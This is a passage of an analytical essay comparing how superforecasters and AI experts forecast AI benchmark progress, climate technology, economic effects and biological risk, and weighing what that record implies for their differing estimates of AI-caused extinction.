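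The time-horizon forecasts suggest that superforecasters as a group were doing something similar. For the rest of 2026, both groups' medians implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from the level forecast for the end of 2026 would take about 1.2 more doublings, or until the autumn of 2027 at the same pace. The superforecasters' median of 2028 is close to that. The experts' median of 2030 implies that progress would slow sharply after 2026, with a doubling time of more than two years. These medians come from separate answers, so few individuals may have held both median views. But it looks as though experts had some argument for a slowdown, or a general feeling that the trend couldn't last, and superforecasters gave it less weight.

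Following the trend can't be the whole explanation, because superforecasters also raised their answers on AI's importance in 2040, where there was no trend to extend. They clearly overtook the experts only on questions with a measured data series. If that pattern holds on other questions, the superforecasters' low numbers in 2022 and early dates in 2026 could both come from trusting recent data, which had changed between those years. LEAP already has the written reasons needed to test this, but Murphy and colleagues sorted them by whether the forecast was high or low, not by who wrote them.

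## When do base rates and trend lines beat judgement, and when do they fail?

If superforecasters overtook experts in 2026 by extending trends, a formula might have done as well, because it can extend a trend without judgement. The 2022 tournament (the XPT) allows a direct test of how well formulas forecast.

### Two mechanical rules

The no-change rule repeats the latest value. If a price is $10 today, the forecast for two years from now is also $10, and if an event has never happened, its forecast probability is about zero. The trend rule repeats the latest change, so if a price fell from $11 to $10 over the past two years, the forecast for two years from now is $9.

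Even with these rules, someone has to decide what to hold constant. For a country's GDP, "no change" could mean the same output as last year or the same growth rate. In a growing economy, a forecast of the same output will be too low almost every year.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat the no-change rule or the trend rule on the tournament's 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the participants' median forecast beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

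An invented example shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose a quantity stands at 100, has been growing by 4 a year, and reaches 107 two years later. The no-change rule gives 100 and misses by 7, while the trend rule gives 108 and misses by 1. Five forecasters guess 90, 100, 105, 115 and 125. They miss by 10.4 on average, but their median guess of 105 misses by 2.

The five forecasters in this example lose to the rule because each adjusts for the details differently and most of the adjustments are too large. They have no shared bias. Losing to a formula is therefore weak evidence that forecasters lacked useful information.

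The tournament's questions also suited the rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose 20 unlikely events each have a 5% chance and one of them happens. A rule that gives all of them 0% gets a Brier score of 0.05, and a forecaster who correctly says 5% every time gets 0.0475, which is only slightly better. Someone who says 1% for half of them and 15% for the other half, without knowing which are likelier, will average about 0.053, which is worse than the rule. The log score would reverse this ranking, because the rule gave no probability to the one event that happened. An Olympiad gold medal for AI was an event of this kind.

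Other questions were about quantities that change slowly, and most of their trends continued. In *Long range subjective probability* (2016), Tetlock and his co-authors recall that his political experts had the same trouble beating base-rate extrapolation when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and macroeconomic indicators one, three or five years ahead. They also complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done, since the original study never showed that the experts were no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

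### Climate technology as a control

The XPT's experts made forecasts about AI that were closer to the actual outcomes than its superforecasters' were. The experts may have had better arguments about AI, or they may just have expected faster progress in technology generally. The questions on climate technology help to distinguish these explanations, because progress there was slow.

| Question, for 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
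|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, per year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The superforecasters and the experts were both much too optimistic, and the experts were further off each time. On carbon capture, a forecast of no change would have been very accurate. Unless plants had been closing since 2022, the amount captured in 2022 was between zero and 0.01 million tonnes, so that forecast would have missed by at most 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters missed by 0.31 million tonnes and the experts by 0.59 million.

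The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture was 32 times the result, so they weren't relying on base rates for that question. Their low forecasts for AI therefore didn't come from a fixed habit of expecting technology to stand still. They seem to have found the case for carbon capture more convincing than the case for language models, and their forecasts for both were wrong.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on the three AI benchmarks, the Olympiad, hydrogen and carbon capture. This made the experts look better on AI, which moved quickly, and worse on hydrogen and carbon capture, which moved slowly. General optimism about technology would produce this pattern even if the experts' arguments about AI were no better than anyone else's.

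But the climate experts and the AI researchers were different people. If optimism explains both results, it is probably that specialists are optimistic about their own subjects, since people who doubt a technology seldom make a career of it. A better test would compare how AI experts and superforecasters answered the climate questions. Two questions are also a very small sample. The tournament has more questions on hydrogen and carbon capture that resolve in 2030, and one on the share of electricity from solar and wind.

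Forecasters had reason to expect AI benchmark records to rise faster than carbon capture. A benchmark record rises as soon as one laboratory releases a better model, whereas the amount of captured carbon rises only when companies finance, build and run more plants. The surveys of AI researchers show a similar divide, in that several software milestones arrived early while laundry-folding and Lego-building robots came late. A forecaster could have drawn this distinction in 2022, though it is much easier to see in hindsight.

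### Extending the FrontierMath trend

The trend rule can give widely different answers, as FrontierMath shows. The best score was 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Suppose a forecaster then wanted to predict the best score at the end of 2026.

The simplest method is to add the same gain again. The score had risen by 38.7 percentage points, so a straight line gives 79.4%. That line can't continue for long, because it would pass 100% in mid-2027.

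A common alternative is to extend the trend in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Adding the same amount to the log-odds every year means multiplying the odds by the same factor every year. The calculation for FrontierMath goes as follows:

- A score of 2% has odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204.
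- A score of 40.7% has odds of 0.407/0.593, or 0.686, which is 33.6 times as high.
- Multiplying by 33.6 again gives odds of 23.1, and 23.1/24.1 is 96%.

On this scale, a rise from 10% to 20% is as large as a rise from 80% to 90%, because each multiplies the odds by 2.25. The resulting curve is S-shaped. It is steepest around 50% and approaches 100% without reaching it.

The starting point matters even more than the curve. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 24% weeks after the benchmark came out. A forecaster could reasonably start from that score or from the 18.7% that Epoch AI later measured.

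| Starting score | Straight line, end of 2026 | Equal steps in log-odds, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 18.7%, Epoch AI's measurement of o3 | 63% | 67% |
| 24%, OpenAI's figure for o3 | 57% | 60% |

Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Only the log-odds curve from 2% came close, reaching 91% at the end of September.

The comparison relies on hindsight, so it doesn't show that forecasters should always extend log-odds from the earliest score. At the end of 2025, a careful forecaster had good reason to start from o3's score. A trend that starts from 2% includes a 22-point jump that took a few weeks, so extending it assumes that 2026 would bring progress on the same scale again.

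The same method did badly on MATH, a benchmark of school contest problems. The best score on Steinhardt's question rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. Growth at the same rate in log-odds would have taken it to about 96% by June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%, close to the middle of the distribution Steinhardt had reached by considering each likely source of improvement separately. Judgement beat the formula on MATH after a jump much like the one o3 produced on FrontierMath.

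### What the corrected test does to the comparison

The 40.7% comes from the original FrontierMath, and the 94% comes from *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the original problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

Suppose that a third of the old problems earned no credit however well a system solved them. The highest possible score was then about 67%, so the old test could never have shown 79% or 96%. Scores on the sound problems alone would have been half as high again as the published ones: 3% instead of 2%, 28% instead of 18.7%, 36% instead of 24%, and 61% instead of 40.7%. Extending the trend from these figures changes the forecasts considerably:

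| Starting score, adjusted | Straight line, end of 2026 | Equal steps in log-odds, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, before o3 | Over 100% | 99% |
| 28%, Epoch AI's measurement of o3 | 94% | 86% |
| 36%, OpenAI's figure for o3 | 86% | 81% |

The forecasts that start from OpenAI's figure for o3 now miss the September score by 8 to 13 points, instead of 34 to 37. The straight line from Epoch AI's measurement predicts exactly 94%. Three starting points, two curves and two versions of the test produce twelve forecasts, so one perfect match is not very surprising.

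The adjustment is rough, because some of the corrections may not have changed the official answer. But one result on the old version suggests that progress did speed up a little. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. The unadjusted forecasts that start from 24% would not have reached 50% until late June or July 2026, after Epoch AI had replaced that version.

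The same post helps check whether the trend measured mathematical ability or familiarity with the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 237 of the 290 main problems then in use. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the hardest tier, it did better on the problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI.

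### The argument behind a trend line

Anyone who extends a trend needs a reason for the shape of the curve. The usual argument for an S-shaped curve is that a benchmark contains a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, so steady improvement in AI raises scores fastest in the middle. This argument depends on a guess about how hard the remaining problems are.

Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he assumed the wrong curve. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend of this kind, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the second step to be from 10% to 12% will forecast far too little progress once scores start to climb. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that score a year early.

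Forecasters who rely on arguments can also expect too much. In May 2025 a researcher at Epoch AI wrote that FrontierMath scores should clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and that 75% would not be an unreasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a system that could solve most of the graduate problems might score around 75%.

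The score was 40.7%. The researcher later gave two explanations. The difficulty levels were a poor guide to what AI could solve, partly because a system could sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument. The researcher had also given too much weight to o3's sudden jump. The errors that Epoch AI found the next year suggest a third explanation, that 75% was probably impossible on the old version. A score of about 61% on the problems without errors would have been well above 50%, so the argument about difficulty may have been better than it looked.

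Forecasters can easily miss limits of this kind even when they are public. The estimated maximum scores for the seven problems in RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research, average 1.82. Some people in AI Digest's survey forecast scores above that for the end of 2025. Their written reasons suggested to Epoch AI that they hadn't considered a maximum, though they might instead have disagreed with the estimates. Others extrapolated from past rates of improvement, but their forecasts differed because they used different methods.

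A trend is also reliable only if the measure stays the same. Most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, changed in July 2025, and about 10% depend on live information from the web. A rise in scores between two dates may therefore reflect easier tasks as well as better AI, and choosing a better curve can't correct for this.

### Benchmarks and the economy

Forecasts of little change have been much more accurate for the economy as a whole. Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. Todd himself expected faster AI progress than most people did, but he too had written that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". Optimists and pessimists about AI largely agreed on this forecast, so its success does little to show which of them understood AI better.

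Employment can stay steady even when AI improves quickly at particular tasks, as the growing number of radiologists shows. GDP is slow to respond partly because AI companies are still small relative to the rest of the economy. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion. That was about 0.1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, so even nearly fivefold growth in a year would have been hard to see in the national figures.

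This also explains how a forecast of no change could be good for GDP but terrible for AI revenue. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models keep getting more impressive at the pace expected by people who think AGI is near, but more useful at the pace expected by people who think it is far away. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception because it grew faster than either group predicted.

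Forecasting no change also worked well for public concern about technology. Some of the survey's respondents expected job losses and growing worry about AI safety to lead more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the share stayed below 1%.

Epoch AI suggests that the respondents did worse on real-world outcomes partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Better data might have improved their revenue forecasts, but probably not their forecasts of public concern, since those who expected concern to rise sharply relied on a story about jobs and safety that the existing figures didn't support.

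Forecasting no change for GDP will stop working well if AI revenue keeps growing at close to its recent pace. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, or about 0.3% of the American economy. If that tripled every year, it would equal about 9% of today's economy after three years. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's effect on output, because some of it replaces other spending and some customers gain far more than they pay. But the calculation shows that the no-change rule could succeed for several years and then fail suddenly, with little warning in the GDP figures.

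The XPT will provide a longer test in 2030, when it resolves questions on labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services.

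## Does accuracy on AI progress show whom to trust about catastrophe?

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Hadshar reports the answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts for three dates. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
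|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The ratios are largest for the nearest dates, so the two groups disagreed partly about timing. The experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks were more accurate than the superforecasters'. That is a good reason to prefer the experts' extinction estimates too only if people who are right about the speed of AI progress also tend to be right about its dangers.

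### Accuracy and risk estimates in the tournament

The XPT's organisers wanted to know whether accurate short-run forecasters hold particular views about long-run risks. After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

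The tournament was too small to reliably detect a weak correlation. The sampling error of a correlation is roughly 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. With all 169 participants, a true correlation would have to be about 0.21 to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. With only the 117 superforecasters and AI experts who estimated the risk of extinction from AI, it would have to be about 0.26. A true correlation of 0.15 would not have been significant at least half the time.

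Even a correlation of 0.15 could matter, because people's estimates of extinction risk vary so much. If one standard deviation in those estimates were, for example, a factor of ten, the estimates of the most and least accurate quarters of participants would differ by a factor of about 2.4 on average. Luck also makes any measured correlation weaker than the true one. If half the variation in accuracy over 38 questions came from luck, a true correlation of 0.20 would show up as about 0.14.

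A bigger limitation is that only four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks. The experts gave higher risk estimates than the superforecasters but were about as accurate overall, so the difference between the groups couldn't produce much correlation between risk estimates and overall accuracy. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might well correlate positively with risk estimates, but that would mostly reflect the difference between the two groups, who also differ in knowledge, effort and attitudes.

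So the result is decent evidence that good forecasters in general don't agree on whether the risk is low or high, but much weaker evidence about people who forecast AI well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament pointed to Samotsvety and Metaculus, which were among the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in two successive annual contests. Both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample and that these forecasters may share a community's views.

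### People who predicted other forecasters well

Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to a subject with "slow accuracy feedback". As a substitute for that feedback, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict others' forecasts. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the forecasters who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

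The differences for AI were large. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the best fifth gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about near-term events, so these differences seemed to be a reason to favour the lower estimates.

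The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people, though. As Hadshar explains, the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may have come from familiarity with one another.

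The penalty for unusual views may also have contributed, since Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave forecasts well below their own group's median.

The later accuracy results don't support the 2023 finding, but they don't directly contradict it either. When the institute measured accuracy itself, more accurate forecasters no longer gave visibly lower risk estimates. But the tournament could easily have missed a weak correlation. Suppose skill at predicting others has a correlation of 0.4 with real accuracy and −0.4 with risk estimates. If nothing else connects accuracy with risk estimates, their correlation would be only 0.4 × −0.4 = −0.16.

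### Two studies of biological risk

The XPT asked about AI progress and AI risk separately. A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, connected them. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how the risk from biological weapons would change if language models reached particular abilities.

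The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and a 1.5% chance if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Generalists gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect a model to match that team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

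In this case, a mistake about AI progress led directly to a mistake about risk. An expert's 0.3% is an average over the futures in which models reach this level soon and those in which they don't. If *p* is the chance that they do, then 0.3% must be at least *p* × 1.5%, so *p* can be at most 20%. An expert who held both median views therefore put the odds at four to one or more against something that was about to happen. Once it happened, the expert's own reasoning implied that the risk estimate should rise about fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%.

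It apparently didn't. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists taken after o3's result. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were different people, and some may not have heard about o3. They may also have counted on safeguards. In the first study, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers screened their customers and orders. Still, the comparison suggests that people's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what they will believe if the hypothetical comes true.

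The second survey's main purpose was to forecast the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025, several of which had their biological safeguards removed.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and language models |
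|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated how well the novices would do and how much the models would help them. The superforecasters were closest and the virologists furthest off, though the difference between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined was not statistically significant. The trial was also small for such a rare outcome. If the two arms were about equal in size, 5.2% and 6.6% correspond to roughly four and five people, so a moderate benefit from the models could have gone undetected.

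These studies show why forecasting capability is not enough to forecast harm. A model matched leading virologists on a written test years earlier than most participants expected, but models of about the same generation gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory. Anyone who had responded to the first result by raising all their forecasts would have done worse on the second. Much stronger models have come out since. The forecasters expected success rates to rise only slowly, to 7% in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

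Accuracy also made little difference to views about risk. The 15 people who forecast the trial best gave a median probability of 0.18% for a major outbreak, compared with 0.3% for everyone. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The overall median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### How far four benchmarks should shift trust

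The experts' better forecasts on the XPT's AI benchmarks should shift some trust towards them. By a rough calculation, the four results together favour the experts by 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. If they were all one surprise about language models, it makes more sense to count the typical ratio once. That ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 3 to 1, which is much closer to the truth.

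Suppose someone starts with equal trust in the two groups and averages their estimates of extinction by 2100. The average is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.38%, or about 1.7%. After a 3 to 1 update, that person gives the experts 75% of the weight and the average rises to 2.3%. Someone who starts out much more trusting of superforecasters ends up with a lower figure:

| Initial weight on experts | Before the update | After 3 to 1 | After 65 to 1 |
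|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The difference between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1 matters most to someone who began as a skeptic. At 65 to 1, four benchmark questions would be enough to make that person nearly as worried as the experts.

Even the smaller update is probably too large, because it assumes that whichever group was better at forecasting test scores is also better at forecasting extinction, and to the same degree. The benchmarks are evidence about how quickly AI improves, but extinction also depends on other things.

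### Whether capable AI arrives, and what happens next

The chance of extinction from AI is roughly the chance that very capable AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. This ignores the possibility that a much weaker system could cause extinction. Benchmark results mainly affect estimates of the first factor, which both groups already considered high.

According to Hadshar's summary of forecasts about dates, superforecasters in the XPT gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The five AI experts who answered gave 87%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of spring 2026, both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

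If the superforecasters' chance of AGI is 80%, their chance of extinction given AGI is 0.38% ÷ 0.8, or about 0.48%. Becoming certain that AGI was coming would therefore raise their overall estimate of extinction only from 0.38% to 0.48%. With the XPT's own figure of 74.8% instead of 80%, it would rise to 0.51%. The same calculation raises the experts' estimate from 3% to about 3.4%.

So if both groups were certain that AGI would arrive this century, the experts' estimate would still be almost seven times the other group's. They disagree almost entirely about the second factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration found the same thing, since both of its camps expected AI to surpass people at most kinds of work this century.

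The calculation has a similar effect on an argument-driven estimate. Hadshar compares the XPT's forecasts with one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk by 2070 into steps:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of advanced AI system: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build and use such systems: 80%.
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but are still attractive to use: 40%.
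- Some of the systems in use then seek power with very damaging results, such as more than $1 trillion of harm: 65%.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives about 14%. Carlsmith's final figure for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%, because all of these steps could happen without causing one. Becoming certain of the first step would raise the 5% to about 7.7%. Rapid progress on benchmarks is good evidence for that step, but weak evidence about how hard safe systems are to build or how people would respond to a dangerous one.

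### Would an early arrival make catastrophe more likely?

One objection to this calculation is that it accounts only for whether AGI arrives by 2100, not when. The benchmark results suggest that it may arrive early, which would leave people less time to prepare and more years in which something could go wrong.

Participants' own answers partly support the objection. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI had arisen by 2070, more than four times the same people's estimate of 0.225% without that condition. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The condition could change the superforecasters' estimate more because they had given AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. The survey's definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or an equally profound transformation.

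Some of the increase may come from the wording. The follow-up question asked about human extinction without mentioning its cause, while the original asked about extinction caused by AI. The 1% could therefore include the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases.

The superforecasters' answer rose from 1% for extinction by 2100 to 3% by 2200, which makes it possible to separate the two parts of the objection. Suppose "AGI by 2070" typically means AGI in about 2055. A 1% risk over the next 45 years is about 0.022% a year, and another two percentage points between 2100 and 2200 is 0.02% a year. Both figures fit a small, constant annual risk once AGI exists. If AGI arrived in 2030 instead, the same annual risk would add up to about 1.5% over the 70 years to 2100.

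So extra years of exposure alone would not bring the superforecasters' estimate close to the experts' 6%. A lack of preparation would also have to raise the yearly risk about fourfold, which is possible. Some XPT teams argued that safety research was falling behind AI development, and that people might have only a few chances to make advanced systems safe if progress was sudden. Others expected the field of AI safety to keep growing and AI systems to help with the work. Nobody has measured how much an extra decade of preparation would reduce the risk, so this part of the dispute still rests on argument.

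A second objection is that anyone who misjudged AI progress so badly may have misjudged the dangers for the same reasons. Whether this is fair depends on why superforecasters gave low estimates of the danger. Some of the reasons in the team summaries were about progress, namely that existing methods would not lead to AGI without new breakthroughs and that past predictions of advanced AI had failed. Later events have weakened those reasons. Other reasons don't depend on the speed of progress, such as the difficulty of reaching everyone in remote places and the expectation that people would fight back.

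A third kind of reason concerns whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems. Some forecasters thought people would refuse because the risk would be obvious, and others replied that people would do it anyway for the sake of efficiency. What companies and governments do with better systems might settle this disagreement, though benchmarks can't.

Even a small doubt about the superforecasters' reasoning raises the average noticeably. If there is a 10% chance that their view of AI is so mistaken that the experts' second factor, 3.4%, should replace their own 0.5%, the average is about 0.8%. This adds 0.3 percentage points, more than twice as much as becoming certain that AGI will arrive. If the chance is 50%, the average is about 2%. The second objection is therefore stronger, but the calculation depends almost entirely on how much doubt a person thinks the benchmark errors justify.

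The same doubt applies to the experts. In the laboratory trial, virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated the novices by the most. An estimate of extinction also depends on how easily an AI system's abilities would lead to physical harm, through a much longer chain of events than three laboratory tasks. Anyone who discounts the superforecasters' second factor because of their forecasts of MATH scores should consider discounting the experts' because of results like those of the laboratory trial.

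### Why nobody can score the extinction estimates

Scoring the forecasts would normally show which group to trust. Suppose an observer could check many independent worlds like this one to see whether AI had caused extinction by 2100. Each extinction would favour the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 7.9, while each survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.027 (0.9962 ÷ 0.97).

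The observer wants enough worlds to favour one estimate by 20 to 1. If the true risk is *p* and the wrong estimate is *q*, each world adds on average

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

to the logarithm of the odds, which has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. If the experts are right, each world adds 0.036 and the observer needs about 83 worlds. If the superforecasters are right, each adds 0.019 and the observer needs about 160.

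We can observe only one world, and no one could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct. If people are still here in 2100, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then give the superforecasters 50.7% of their trust, up from 50%.

Smaller disasters happen more often, but most are still too rare to show soon whose forecasts are better. The biological-risk study gives two estimates of the risk, 0.3% and 1.5% a year. Assuming the risk stays constant, gathering enough evidence to favor the correct estimate by 20 to 1 would take about 250 years if the higher one is right and about 410 if the lower one is.

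### Evidence from other long-range forecasts

Nobody can score the extinction estimates, so the case for trusting superforecasters rests on their earlier results, which came mostly from questions that looked two years ahead or less. *Is it so much to ask*, a post about forecasts of existential risk, cites a 2019 literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters. Nobody knows whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

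The best direct evidence is from politics. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders, where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

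This is mildly encouraging for the AI experts, because it suggests that specialists who lead on short-range questions may keep some of that lead at longer range. But both political subjects changed slowly, and the researchers could check forecasts for many countries. Neither is true of a single unprecedented event. The spread of nuclear weapons also resembles the arrival of capable AI more than it resembles extinction, since the first two are about who will be able to build something.

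More evidence will come in 2030, when the XPT's next set of questions resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030, and whether the best forecasters over five to eight years have distinctive views on existential risk. Even a strong result would leave seventy years between the last scored forecast and 2100.

### The case for starting from base rates

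People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't happened. Many predictions of lesser disasters have failed too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer people then. His explicit causal argument about population and food left out how much farmers could increase their harvests, and an argument about AI could easily leave out something just as important.

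This record is weaker evidence about extinction than it seems, because people can only look back on extinction predictions that failed. The observed failure rate would be 100% however large the risk had been. Predictions of famines and wars don't have this problem, because many people survive those disasters and can record them.

Better evidence for the base-rate side comes from the other risks in the XPT. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader worked out that nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.074%. The experts' estimate was 7.4 times the superforecasters', close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI, although the gap in percentage points was much larger for AI.

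Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for biological risks in general, but a slightly lower estimate for a catastrophe from a natural disease (0.85% against 1%). Across the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to do so for nuclear weapons and disease as well.

A better understanding of AI progress could explain why the AI experts were more worried about AI, but it wouldn't explain a gap of the same proportion over nuclear war. A simpler explanation is that people who choose to study a danger, or to join a tournament about human extinction, tend to give high estimates of it. That would apply to the AI experts even if all their benchmark forecasts had been perfect. It doesn't show that their estimates are too high, because the superforecasters could be too low on every risk, but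 it makes the experts' success on benchmarks a less convincing reason to prefer their 3% estimate.

### The case for starting from arguments

A base rate is only useful if the past cases resemble the new one, and no earlier technology could do most of the work people do. A forecaster who starts from the history of technology gets a risk of extinction near zero, while one who starts from the history of less intelligent species gets a high risk. Choosing between these histories requires an argument about what AI will be like, so a forecaster who reports only the base rate has left out the most important step.

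The benchmark errors also suggest that superforecasters have a particular weakness in judging new things. Many of them discounted recent AI progress because earlier excitement about AI had ended in disappointment. They reasoned in much the same way about extinction, and the poor record of past predictions was one of their main arguments for a low estimate. This reasoning failed on AI progress, which could be checked within three years. That is the best argument that accuracy on progress should carry over to risk, because it identifies a shared cause of error and doesn't depend on the experts being wiser in general.

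Very low forecasts are also hard to correct. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the individual answers, found that between five and eight superforecasters gave a probability of exactly zero on each of four questions about extinction. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise a forecast of zero. These forecasters may have rounded down a tiny number, but the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

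The argument-driven case is weakest in its later steps, which have hardly been tested. Forecasters who argued that larger models would keep improving have been right on several resolved questions, but those who argue that very capable systems would seek power, and that people would fail to stop them, have no similar record. Some of them gave a step like Carlsmith's a probability of 40%, while others would say 4%.

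The groups disagreed much less about how to use extra resources than their estimates suggest. The XPT asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The XPT also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on prevention. In their final answers, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.
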